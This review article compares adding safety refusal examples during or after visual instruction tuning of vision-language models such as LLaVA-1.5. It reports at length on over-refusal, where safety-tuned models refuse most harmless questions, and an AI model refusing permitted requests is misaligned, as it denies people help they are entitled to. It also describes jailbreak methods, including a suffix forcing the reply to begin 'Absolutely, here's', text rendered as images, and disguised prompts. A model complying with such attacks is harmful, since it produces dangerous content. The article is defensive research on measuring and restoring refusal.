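# Adding safety examples during visual instruction tuning or afterward: timing, amount and cost

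## How visual instruction tuning weakens refusal, and two ways to add safety data

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures. Developers usually start with a chat model that follows instructions and refuses many harmful requests, attach the encoder, and train the combination on images with questions and answers. This training stage, called visual instruction tuning, teaches the model to follow instructions about pictures, but it also tends to weaken the model's refusals, so that it answers more harmful requests than the original chat model did, including requests that involve no picture.

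Developers can repair weakened refusal with safety examples, which are training examples meant to teach refusal. Each usually pairs a harmful request with a refusal. In mixed tuning, developers blend these examples into the visual instruction tuning data and train on both in a single run. In post-hoc tuning, they finish visual instruction tuning first, then train the model on safety examples in a short, separate run. Researchers disagree about which method works better, how many examples it takes, and how much it reduces the model's helpfulness.

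### From chat model to vision-language model

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, a model built entirely from public data (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). It has three parts. The image encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, turns a picture into a grid of numerical features. The projector, a small two-layer network, converts those features into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, processes the picture and the user's text as one sequence and writes an answer. Vicuna has either 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (7B or 13B).

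*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes which parts of the model change in each of the two training stages. The alignment stage trains only the projector, on 558,000 image-text pairs. The language model stays frozen, so its behavior on plain text cannot change. Visual instruction tuning then trains both the projector and the language model on 665,000 examples, while the encoder stays frozen. The examples include questions with one-word answers, text to read off an image, objects to locate, longer conversations about pictures, and some text-only chats. Training makes each example's answer more probable. Nearly all of those answers do what the user asked, so nothing in this stage reinforces refusal.

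### The loss of refusal

Text-only prompts are the cleanest way to see how visual instruction tuning affects refusal. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave identical text prompts to Vicuna and to the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, with random sampling turned off, and counted how often each answered instead of refusing. For harmful requests, this share is the attack success rate (ASR), and lower is safer. They then repeated the measurement on copies of LLaVA-1.5 they had retrained on cleaned data.

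| Share of prompts answered (%) | Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7B, cleaned data | Vicuna-13B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13B, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 9.5 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| AdvBench, plain requests | 3.3 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| AdvBench, with a jailbreak suffix | 69.4 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 49.8 | 74.2 | 63.5 |
| XSTest, safe questions | 74.0 | 91.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 | 85.2 | 83.2 |

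XSTest has 200 unsafe questions, so the 7B model went from answering 19 of them to answering 53. As the bottom row shows, LLaVA-1.5 also answers more of the harmless questions that only sound dangerous, which Vicuna often refused. The model seems to have become more likely to answer in general, a compliance bias, and later sections discuss what happens inside it. MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model built on Meta's Llama-2-Chat, showed a similar change. Its ASR rose from 3.0% to 16.5% on unsafe XSTest questions and from zero to 19.0% on plain AdvBench requests.

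One possible cause is harmful training data. Zong and colleagues ran Llama-Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, over the LLaVA training set, and it flagged 247 samples, less than 0.04% of the visual instruction data. The harmful material included erotic roleplay, a tirade against people who celebrate Christmas and a Serbian-language song about drugs. Removing the flagged samples and retraining lowered the share of unsafe questions that the 7B model answered from 26.5% to 22.5%. That is a drop of eight questions, out of the 34 extra ones that LLaVA-1.5 had answered.

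Cleaning did more in other settings. Zong and colleagues also trained versions with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. The 7B LoRA version was worse before cleaning, at 31.0%, and cleaning brought it to 21.5%, about level with the fully trained model. They suspect that LoRA picks up a small amount of harmful data more readily. After cleaning, the 13B model answered only two more unsafe questions than Vicuna-13B, although the gap on the jailbreak suffix stayed wide. Their conclusion that cleaning only partially restores safety is therefore well supported for the 7B model and for jailbreaks, but weakly supported for plain requests to the 13B model. They give a single figure for each setting, so differences of a few questions could be noise.

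Lee and colleagues instead filtered the data before training. In both training stages, they removed every example whose text Llama-Guard 3 classified as unsafe or whose image an automatic detector flagged as not safe for work. They then trained a LLaVA-style model built on Llama-2-Chat 7B. Its average ASR on text prompts still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. That average is weighted heavily toward WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that includes many jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around refusal), where ASR rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On SorryBench, a broader refusal benchmark, ASR rose fourfold, from 6.5% to 26.2%.

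The filter surely missed some harmful examples, and Lee and colleagues did not train a matching Llama-2 model on unfiltered data, so their experiment doesn't show how much the filtering helped. It does make it hard to attribute the loss mainly to harmful examples. They also report a rise from 11.6% to 58.7% for a model built on Vicuna. However, all four scores they list for that model match, to the decimal, their scores for the released LLaVA-1.5, whose training data had no such filtering, so the Vicuna result may not be evidence about filtered data.

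Both groups scored answers automatically, while Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) labeled theirs by hand in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*. They compared three vision-language models with the chat models they were built on: LLaVA-1.5 13B with Vicuna, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat. They asked each model 40 questions from eight prohibited scenarios, alone and combined with four jailbreak prompts. Every vision-language model produced harmful answers more often than its chat model did. LLaVA-1.5 gave 6% more harmful answers than Vicuna without a jailbreak and 27.5% more with one. The sample is small and the labelers agreed only moderately well, but all three vision-language models showed the increase, although they connect vision to language in different ways.

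The models comply with harmful requests more often when the prompt includes an image. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87.5% of harmful requests about harmless images in Zong and colleagues' test set, and Lee and colleagues' filtered model had an average ASR of 96.2% on three image benchmarks. Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat cannot take images, so there are no figures from before visual instruction tuning to compare these with. Some of these failures probably occur because the model never learned to refuse requests with images, not because it lost the ability.

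The 2024 studies mostly used chat models from 2023, which are now several generations old. The percentages they report show how this training recipe affected those models and are a poor guide to the refusal rates of current ones.

### Mixed tuning and post-hoc tuning, step by step

Zong and colleagues developed and tested both procedures. A few months later, Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggested two similar remedies but tested neither. One was to show the model appropriate refusals during visual instruction tuning, and the other was to make safety part of the final training stage.

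For mixed tuning of LLaVA-1.5, a developer does the following:

1. Convert the safety examples to the format of the visual instruction data. Zong and colleagues supply a script for this.
2. Add them to the 665,000 existing examples, once each, with no duplication to increase their weight.
3. Go back to the model as it stood before visual instruction tuning, meaning the original Vicuna plus the projector from the alignment stage.
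4. Run visual instruction tuning with its usual settings.

Post-hoc tuning starts at the other end:

1. Take the finished vision-language model.
2. Combine the safety examples with some benign data, which are ordinary harmless examples with helpful answers. Zong and colleagues drew 5,000 at random from the model's original training set. Their purpose is to prevent over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.
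3. Train on this small set for a few passes. For LLaVA-1.5 they used three passes, with a learning rate of 0.00001 when updating all the weights and 0.0002 with LoRA.

Mixed tuning requires the instruction data, the intermediate model, the training code and enough computing power to repeat the main training stage. Liu and colleagues report that this stage takes about 20 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Post-hoc tuning requires only a finished model whose weights the developer can change and a few thousand examples, and the benign examples need not come from the model's original training set. Zong and colleagues tuned the 7B model in less than an hour on two A100s. An outside group that downloads a model can therefore do post-hoc tuning on a small budget, while mixed tuning is practical mostly for the model's original developer.

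The two procedures differ in more than timing. Zong and colleagues' safety set contains about 2,000 refusals. The safety fraction, which is the number of safety examples divided by all examples in the same run, is 0.3% in the mixed run and about a quarter in the post-hoc run, or about 80 times as high. The model trains on each refusal once in the mixed run and three times in the post-hoc run. At the batch size of 128 that Zong and colleagues used, the mixed run takes roughly 5,200 update steps and the post-hoc run fewer than 200. If one procedure beats the other, the cause could be any of these differences or the order of training.

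Post-hoc tuning also varies between papers. *DREAM* (2025) uses the same 5,000 benign examples but makes only one pass over the data. *SafeCoT* (2025) mixes safety data and general data in equal parts. Lee and colleagues call post-hoc tuning "sequential learning" and mixed tuning "multitask learning". They describe a sequential run on safety data alone and mention no added benign data.

### What VLGuard contains

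Most of these experiments draw their safety examples from VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues built for the purpose. It has 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images, all taken from five existing collections. Privacy Alert, a set of Flickr photographs labeled as private or public, supplied 900 of the training images. Another 500 came from Hateful Memes, 300 from a dataset of potentially harmful objects such as weapons and cigarettes, 200 from a collection of clickbait and deceptive advertisements, and 100 from a set of harmful political memes.

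GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, wrote the rest. Zong and colleagues gave it each picture with the same prompt, and it first had to decide whether the image was harmful. For a harmful image, GPT-4V assigned a category, wrote one instruction about the picture, and wrote a refusal with an explanation. For a safe image, it wrote a question about understanding the picture, with a helpful answer, and a question that OpenAI's usage policy would forbid it to answer, with a refusal. Zong and colleagues designed the set this way because either the image or the text can be harmful, and a model has to catch both.

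One harmful image is an advertisement with a home cure for ringing in the ears. It is paired with an instruction to follow the advertisement's medical advice, and the example answer is a refusal because the advice doesn't come from a qualified source. One safe image shows a woman listening to a musician. The harmless question asks what her expression suggests, and the answer is interest or curiosity. The harmful question asks for personal details about the people in the picture, and the answer is a refusal on privacy grounds.

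As the advertisement shows, "harmful" covers a lot of fairly mild material. The categories include professional advice and political content, as well as violence, sexual content, disinformation and several kinds of discrimination. GPT-4V's labels also determine which samples count as harmful. One of the researchers labeled 100 samples without first seeing GPT-4V's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 81. Of the 50 samples GPT-4V had labeled safe, the researcher judged 11 unsafe.

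VLGuard's training set has 1,023 harmful images with one pair each and 977 safe images with two pairs each, or 2,977 pairs in all. Of these, 2,000 teach refusal and 977 teach the model to help. The body of Zong and colleagues' paper swaps the image counts, giving 977 harmful and 1,023 safe, but the appendix breakdown is right, because its nine harmful subcategories add up to 1,023. Later work, including *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), repeats the swapped counts.

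### How researchers test refusal

Besides VLGuard's own test images, five test sets come up repeatedly:

- AdvBench is a text-only list of about 500 harmful instructions. Zong and colleagues use it plain and with a suffix that tells the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's", a simple jailbreak.
- XSTest, also text-only, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a Python process. The safe half measures over-refusal.
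- FigStep turns 500 harmful questions into pictures of text, typically a heading above an empty numbered list, and asks the model to fill in the list.
- MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 harmful questions, each with a related image. *SafeCoT* trains on 90% of these samples, so its scores on the remainder are not comparable with those of models that never saw any of them.
- MOSSBench pairs harmless requests with images that may look alarming, and so tests over-refusal where a picture is involved.

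Researchers then have to decide what counts as a refusal. A simple method is word matching, where the researcher lists stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. This misclassifies answers that neither refuse nor do harm. When asked how to screen job candidates by race, some models in the study by Pantazopoulos and colleagues responded with measures against discrimination. The human labelers called such answers neutral, but word matching would count them as successful attacks. Word matching can also make the opposite error, counting an answer as a refusal when the model apologizes and then complies.

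The alternative is a judge model, which classifies the answer as safe or unsafe, but judge models make mistakes too. When LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote a fake product review on request, Llama-Guard classified it as safe, perhaps because the review itself looks harmless. Because of such mistakes, Zong and colleagues kept word matching as their main method and put the Llama-Guard scores in an appendix.

The size of the measured loss depends considerably on the scoring method. On the unsafe XSTest questions, ASR under Llama-Guard is 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 11.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 9.5% and 26.5% under word matching. At 13B, Llama-Guard shows no loss on these questions, with both models at 1.0%. The results of the cleaning experiment are also less consistent under Llama-Guard. For the fully trained 7B model, cleaning lowers ASR on the unsafe XSTest questions from 11.0% to 8.0% but raises it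 on plain AdvBench requests from 6.9% to 9.4%. Both methods show a rise from Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B on direct requests. For the 13B model, the evidence of a loss on direct requests comes from word matching and from the hand labels of Pantazopoulos and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard 3 to score harmful requests. To identify refusals of harmless questions, the body of their paper describes keyword matching, but the appendix describes asking GPT-4. Their over-refusal figures are among the highest in this literature, and it is unclear which method produced them.

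## Experiments that compare mixing with tuning afterward

Two research groups have compared mixed and post-hoc safety tuning on the same vision-language models. Zong and colleagues found the two about equally good. Both removed most harmful answers and left the models willing to answer most harmless questions. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the mixed model still answered many harmful text prompts, and the post-hoc model refused most of the harmless questions in XSTest.

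The studies mostly agree that either method works well on harmful requests that come with an image. The over-refusal in the second study is probably due more to what went into the post-hoc run than to its timing. The mixed model's failure on text is harder to explain.

### Similar results when the post-hoc run includes benign data

Zong and colleagues used the VLGuard training set for both methods and added 5,000 benign examples in the post-hoc runs. In the mixed runs, VLGuard made up 0.3% of the data for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.1% for MiniGPT-v2. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with full fine-tuning and MiniGPT-v2 with LoRA. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, where lower is better, while higher is better in the last column.

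| Model | FigStep (%) | AdvBench with jailbreak suffix (%) | XSTest, unsafe questions (%) | XSTest, safe questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no safety data | 90.4 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mixed | 0.0 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 82.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc | 0.0 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 80.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, no safety data | 92.9 | 74.2 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, mixed | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 84.0 |
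| LLaVA-1.5-13B, post-hoc | 0.0 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 77.2 |
| MiniGPT-v2, no safety data | 93.6 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 88.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 84.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2, post-hoc | 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 81.2 |

The improvement from either method is far larger than the difference between them. At 7B, the mixed model answered four more of the 250 safe questions than the post-hoc model, and four fewer of the 200 unsafe ones. It also did slightly better against the jailbreak suffix, but at 13B the post-hoc model did better on that test. On VLGuard's harmful requests about harmless images, both methods cut the 7B model's ASR from 87.5% to 0.9%.

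Both 7B models also refused more of the unsafe XSTest questions and jailbreak requests than the original Vicuna-7B, and answered more of the safe questions. On these tests, a few thousand safety examples more than offset the loss of safety from visual instruction tuning.

Zong and colleagues trained five pairs of models, counting the LoRA versions of LLaVA-1.5. In every pair, the mixed model answered more of the safe XSTest questions and fewer of the unsafe ones. The difference on safe questions ranged from one question to 17. (One score on the unsafe questions, 0.1% for a mixed 13B model, must be a misprint, since one question out of 200 is 0.5%.) The advantage on unsafe questions was consistent only when answers were scored by word matching. When Llama-Guard scored them, the model tuned afterward was safer in both 7B pairs, the mixed model was safer in two others, and the last pair tied.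 These results are some evidence that mixing causes slightly less over-refusal on text, but little evidence that it makes the model safer.

MiniGPT-v2 is the only case where post-hoc tuning led to noticeably fewer refusals of plain requests than mixing did. After post-hoc tuning, it still answered 3.0% of AdvBench requests without the suffix, while the mixed model answered none. Its post-hoc run was much lighter than LLaVA-1.5's, with a single pass over the data and a LoRA learning rate one-twentieth as high, so a weaker result is unsurprising. Neither method fully fixed MiniGPT-v2 on VLGuard's harmful images, where the ASR was 10.2% with mixing and 12.4% with post-hoc tuning.

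Human judgments were broadly similar for the two methods. Three raters compared each tuned model's answers with the original model's on 30 samples from each part of the VLGuard test set, without knowing which model wrote which answer. For harmful requests and harmful images, they preferred the tuned LLaVA-1.5 models at least 90% of the time. The methods differed most for MiniGPT-v2 on harmful requests about harmless images, where raters preferred the mixed version to the original 90% of the time and the post-hoc version 77% of the time, a difference of about four samples. Zong and colleagues also tried two automated attacks, and each method resisted one of them better than the other method did.

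With these models, a developer can expect roughly the same results on these tests from either recipe. This near tie doesn't show that timing is irrelevant, because the recipes also differ in other ways.

### Different weaknesses when the post-hoc run uses VLGuard alone

Lee and colleagues applied both methods, again with VLGuard, to the model they had built from Llama-2-Chat 7B and filtered data. The last column below gives the share of safe XSTest questions the model refused, and the others give attack success rates. Lower is better in every column.

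| Model | SorryBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | MM-SafetyBench (%) | SIUO (%) | FigStep (%) | XSTest, safe questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, text only | 6.5 | 10.9 | – | – | – | 68.0 |
| After visual instruction tuning | 26.2 | 58.1 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 19.6 |
| Mixed | 15.8 | 48.6 | 0.4 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Post-hoc | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 73.2 |

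The mixed model did well on most requests with images. Its average ASR was 3.1%, compared with 0.7% for the post-hoc model. But it gave harmful answers to 39.5% of the 167 cases in SIUO ("safe inputs but unsafe output"), in which a harmless picture and a harmless sentence together make a dangerous request. SIUO has little weight in the average because the other two tests have more than 2,000 prompts in total. If the three tests counted equally, the averages would be 13.3% for the mixed model and 2.5% for the post-hoc model.

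Mixing helped only a little on text prompts, lowering average ASR from 54.4% to 44.8%, compared with 10.4% for the original chat model. Lee and colleagues tested the model every 400 steps and report that text safety kept declining during the mixed run, even though the training data included refusals throughout.

Post-hoc tuning reduced the text average to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of the safe XSTest questions. The original Llama-2-Chat had already refused 68.0% of them. Visual instruction tuning had made the model less cautious, and post-hoc tuning made it slightly more cautious than the original.

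Lee and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment with Vicuna-7B, which refused only 27.3% of the safe questions to begin with. The vision-language model built on it refused 92.8% after post-hoc tuning. The version with safety examples mixed into visual instruction tuning refused 27.8%, close to the original, but its attack success rate (ASR) on text was 51.1%.

The post-hoc models may have learned something about recognizing harm, but their low ASR alone is weak evidence of it because they also refuse so many harmless questions. A model that refuses nine in ten harmless questions will have a low ASR on almost any set of harmful ones, whether or not it can tell the two apart.

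Lee and colleagues reduced the post-hoc model's over-refusal by averaging its weights with those of a second model, which they had trained further on ordinary conversations about images. For Llama-2-Chat, they weighted the safety-tuned model at 40% and the other at 60%. The merged Vicuna model refused 31.1% of safe questions, down from 92.8%, and its ASR stayed near 1% on both text and images. It still scored below the mixed model on general capability.

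### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of base model doesn't explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues found the same two weaknesses with both Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna-7B, the model on which LLaVA-1.5-7B is built.

The most likely cause of the over-refusal is a lack of benign data in the post-hoc run, where Lee and colleagues seem to have used only VLGuard. VLGuard's helpful answers are all about pictures, and refusals outnumber them two to one. When Zong and colleagues left out the 5,000 benign examples, their post-hoc model refused 58% of the safe XSTest questions instead of 19%.

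*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) reports similar evidence from LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on VLGuard either alone or with 5,000 general examples from LLaVA's data. Adding the general examples raised the share of harmless requests the model answered from 9% to 43% on one benchmark and from 21% to 58% on another. It also lowered the share of harmful requests the model blocked, from 100% to 97% on the first benchmark and from 90% to 76% on the second. If Lee and colleagues had added benign data, their post-hoc model would probably have refused fewer harmless questions and answered a few more harmful ones, which would have brought it closer to the earlier results.

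That is an inference, since Lee and colleagues didn't run the experiment with benign data added. It may also be incomplete, because their post-hoc Vicuna model refused 92.8% of the safe questions, far more than the 58% that Zong and colleagues saw without benign data. Heavier training could be one reason for the difference. Lee and colleagues list a single pass over the data in their training settings, but also report that safety tuning took about an hour on four H100 processors. At the speed of their main training, one pass over VLGuard should take only a minute or two, so either most of the hour was overhead or the model saw each refusal many times.

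The groups' measurements of over-refusal don't agree well either. For the released LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zong and colleagues counted refusals on 9% of the safe XSTest questions, while Lee and colleagues counted 25%. The figures are 32% and 68% for Llama-2-Chat 7B, but 26% and 27% for Vicuna-7B. Different system prompts or different ways of identifying a refusal could explain these gaps. Such differences in method don't account for a rate of 92.8%, but they make smaller differences between the two studies unreliable.

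The poor text safety of the mixed models is more puzzling, because the two groups' mixed runs on Vicuna-7B were almost identical. Both followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe and added the same 2,000 or so refusals to hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples. Yet Lee and colleagues' mixed model had an ASR of 51.1% on text, while Zong and colleagues measured 10.6% on theirs, even with a jailbreak suffix. Lee and colleagues filtered the ordinary examples first and used batches of 64 instead of 128, but neither change seems likely to weaken refusal this much.

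When Zong and colleagues rescored the suffix test with Llama-Guard, an earlier version of the judge used in the other study, ASR was 11.9% for the mixed 7B model and 13.2% for the post-hoc one. These figures are close to those from word matching, so the scoring method doesn't explain why the two studies differ.

This leaves the prompts as the most plausible explanation. Neither group ran the other's harmful text prompts. Zong and colleagues used plainly worded requests and one fixed jailbreak suffix, while WildJailbreak, which dominates the other study's average, disguises its requests in many different ways. WildJailbreak isn't simply harder, because the original chat models resisted disguised requests fairly well. Llama-2-Chat answered only 10.9% of its prompts, and Vicuna-7B had an average text ASR of 11.6% in the same study, even though the jailbreak suffix had worked on Vicuna 69.4%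 of the time. Visual instruction tuning seems to have damaged that resistance, and the refusals in VLGuard, which mostly respond to openly worded requests about pictures, may not have been enough to preserve it.

Results on SorryBench suggest that disguise is only part of the explanation. Mixing lowered ASR there from 26.2% to 15.8%, still more than twice the original chat model's 6.5%. Running the mixed model from Zong and colleagues on SorryBench and WildJailbreak would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and would require no new training.

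To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on identical examples, the same number of times and at the same learning rate, spreading the refusals throughout the run for one copy and placing them at the end for the other. Neither group did this, so although their results can help people choose between the two recipes, they can't show that the order of training made the difference.

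### Further tests on LLaVA-1.5

Two later papers tested both kinds of model with other questions, and their results look more like the near tie that Zong and colleagues found. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) evaluated mixed and post-hoc versions of LLaVA-1.5 at both sizes, with full training and with LoRA. They cite Zong and colleagues for both methods and use the same model names, so they may have tested the existing models instead of training new ones. If so, they independently tested the first study's models but did not replicate the training.

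On harmful VLGuard requests, all eight safety-tuned models had an ASR of 0.2–1.6%, down from 64–68%. They did less well on SPA-VL, a separate collection of safety-related questions about images, where ASR fell from 45–50% to 14–22% for the mixed models and 12–20% for the post-hoc models. The post-hoc version was safer in all four pairs, but by no more than 2.3 percentage points.

Both methods led to severe over-refusal on SPA-VL. Before safety tuning, the models refused 15% to 20% of its harmless questions. The mixed models refused 59% to 69%, and the post-hoc models refused 57% to 62%. The mixed model refused more in three of the four pairs, so its small advantage on XSTest's text questions doesn't extend to these images. On VLGuard's own harmless questions, every model refused fewer than 5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to shallow cues in the safety data, such as the opening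 word of a request.

The amount of benign data can only partly explain how often models over-refuse. A mixed run contains hundreds of thousands of benign examples, far more than any post-hoc run in these studies, yet the mixed models still refused most harmless SPA-VL questions. Adding benign data seems to prevent over-refusal mainly on questions that resemble the benign data.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the other comparison, using LLaVA-1.5-13B. Both methods reduced ASR on FigStep from 50% to zero. The paper also used MSSBench, which pairs an ordinary instruction with one picture that makes it safe to follow and another that makes it dangerous. GPT-4o judged whether the model responded appropriately. The original model responded appropriately in 99.7% of safe situations, the mixed model in 97.7% and the post-hoc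 model in 95.3%. In dangerous situations the figures were 2.7%, 7.0% and 10.0%. The post-hoc model was a little more cautious than the mixed model in both situations, but neither method taught the model to recognize when a picture makes an ordinary instruction dangerous.

None of these later tests used disguised text prompts like those in WildJailbreak, so they don't settle the disagreement over the mixed model's text safety.

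### Computing cost

Which method takes less compute depends on whether the developer has already trained the model. Repeating visual instruction tuning for a finished LLaVA-1.5 takes about 160 processor-hours on A100s, while a post-hoc run on the 7B model takes fewer than two, according to timings from Liu and colleagues and Zong and colleagues. Post-hoc tuning thus takes at most a few percent of the processor time of a repeat run. The saving was proportionally smaller for Lee and colleagues, whose complete conversion of a chat model into a vision-language model took about six hours on four H100s, compared with about one hour for the safety run.

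For a developer who hasn't yet done visual instruction tuning, mixing takes slightly less compute than a separate safety run afterward. Mixing in VLGuard adds about 3,000 examples to 665,000, which lengthens the run by less than half a percent, or less than one of those 160 processor-hours. Either way, the extra compute is trivial compared with the main training.

The difference becomes important when developers want to revise the safety data, because mixing requires another full run for each new version. Trying ten versions on LLaVA-1.5 would take about 1,600 processor-hours with mixing and fewer than 20 with post-hoc tuning of the 7B model. The smaller amount of compute needed for repeated attempts may be a stronger practical argument for post-hoc tuning than any difference in the safety scores.

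### The missing comparison on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a newer vision-language model both ways. Ding and colleagues wanted to include Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, two stronger models with public weights, but had no access to the models' training data. Without it they could not do the mixing, so they could test only post-hoc versions.

Those versions refused far more than the post-hoc LLaVA-1.5 had. In MSSBench's safe situations, the share of appropriate responses fell from 99.2% to 64.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 99.7% to 63.3% for InternVL2.5. In dangerous situations, it rose from 5% or less to about 60% for both, which Ding and colleagues attribute to indiscriminate refusal rather than better judgment. They describe the training data for these models as 2,000 safety examples and 1,000 benign ones, all from VLGuard. This is essentially the post-hoc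 recipe that produced heavy over-refusal for Lee and colleagues, so timing alone can't explain the result. When Ding and colleagues used VLGuard to tune MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a model that reasons before it answers, its share of appropriate responses in safe situations fell from 96.0% to 78.7%.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests to locate something in a picture raised its refusal rate on one test set from 9.7% to 96.5%. The paper also cites Rong and colleagues (2026), who tuned the reasoning version of the same model on VLGuard and found that it then refused 95% of harmless MOSSBench requests, up from 21%.

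Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, survey safety fine-tuning methods, including VLGuard, but report no comparison of mixing with tuning afterward. Any group could run one on a newer model whose instruction data are public. Qwen and InternVL models tuned for safety afterward have high refusal rates, but without mixed versions of these models, it is unknown whether mixing would have produced lower rates.

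## Experiments that vary the amount of safety data

In post-hoc tuning, a few hundred safety examples are enough to make a vision-language model refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, but making it resist jailbreaks takes more. The minimum for mixed tuning is unknown because Zong and colleagues tried only one amount per model. The content of the examples seems to matter at least as much as their number. In mixed tuning of the same model, 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests prevented a type of attack that 33,000 examples of refusing harmless questions did not.

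### Count, fraction and steps

A number of examples means little without the size of the run around it. Zong and colleagues used the same 2,000 VLGuard refusals in both of their procedures for LLaVA-1.5. Those refusals are 0.3% of the mixed run, with its 665,000 ordinary examples, and 28.6% of the post-hoc run, with its 5,000. (The second figure drops to about 25% if VLGuard's roughly 1,000 helpful answers count as separate examples instead of as parts of the same conversations.)

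| | Mixed | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the data | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All examples in the data | 667,000 | 7,000 |
| Safety fraction | 0.3% | 28.6% |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 3 |
| Update steps, at 128 examples per batch | about 5,200 | about 160 |
| Average refusals per batch | 0.4 | 37 |
| Refusals processed in total | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Other examples processed in total | 665,000 | 15,000 |

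Training updates the model's weights once per batch, in a direction that combines the effects of all the batch's examples. If the data are well shuffled, about two-thirds of the batches in the mixed run contain no refusals, and most of the others contain one refusal and 127 ordinary examples. Every batch in the post-hoc run contains dozens of refusals.

The mixed model also processes 44 times as many ordinary examples as the post-hoc model. Adding refusals to a fixed set of ordinary data raises both the number of refusals and their share of the training data, so the result can't show which of them matters.

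### From 100 to 2,000 examples

The idea that a few hundred refusals can make a model much safer comes from research on text-only models. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of machine-written instructions and answers. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on each combination with LoRA, for four passes. This was a form of mixed tuning, since each run included both refusals and ordinary instructions. Unlike Vicuna, LLaMA had no earlier safety training, so it had to learn refusal from scratch.

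The safety examples came from questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe responses, most of them refusals. The researchers scored the trained models' answers with OpenAI's moderation tool and a model the researchers had trained on human ratings of harmfulness.

Without safety data, LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Measured harm began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 produced a large reduction. Scores on three standard language benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of the original at every amount of safety data. Tests on LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B gave similar results.

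Adding safety data also led to over-refusal. With 2,000 safety examples, the model refused or otherwise mishandled more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect the training data contained too few harmless prompts like these.

The form of the safety examples also made a difference. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as writing a guide to breaking in. The models trained on questions complied with malicious instructions more often. All of these experiments tested direct requests, not jailbreaks.

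Zong and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only with post-hoc tuning. They used LoRA and varied the number of VLGuard samples from 100 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of benign data constant. The table compares the fraction each number makes up in post-hoc tuning, assuming the usual 5,000 benign examples, with the fraction it would make up in LLaVA-1.5's visual instruction tuning (last column). Zong and colleagues tested only the amount in the bottom row during visual instruction tuning.

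| Safety examples | Fraction in Bianchi and colleagues | Fraction in Zong and colleagues' post-hoc runs | Fraction if mixed into LLaVA-1.5's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 16.7% | 0.15% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 23.1% | 0.23% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 28.6% | 0.30% |

A small number of safety examples was enough to improve refusal of plain harmful requests, but resistance to the jailbreak suffix kept improving as the number grew. With the full set, the LoRA model answered 12.3% of the harmful requests that included the suffix, down from 78.3% for the original model.

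Of the plain requests, those from AdvBench were an easy test. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 6.5% of them before any safety tuning, so even a weak intervention could eliminate most of those answers. The unsafe XSTest questions left more room for improvement, since the model had answered 26.5% of them. The finding that few examples suffice therefore applies to requests that the model already mostly refused.

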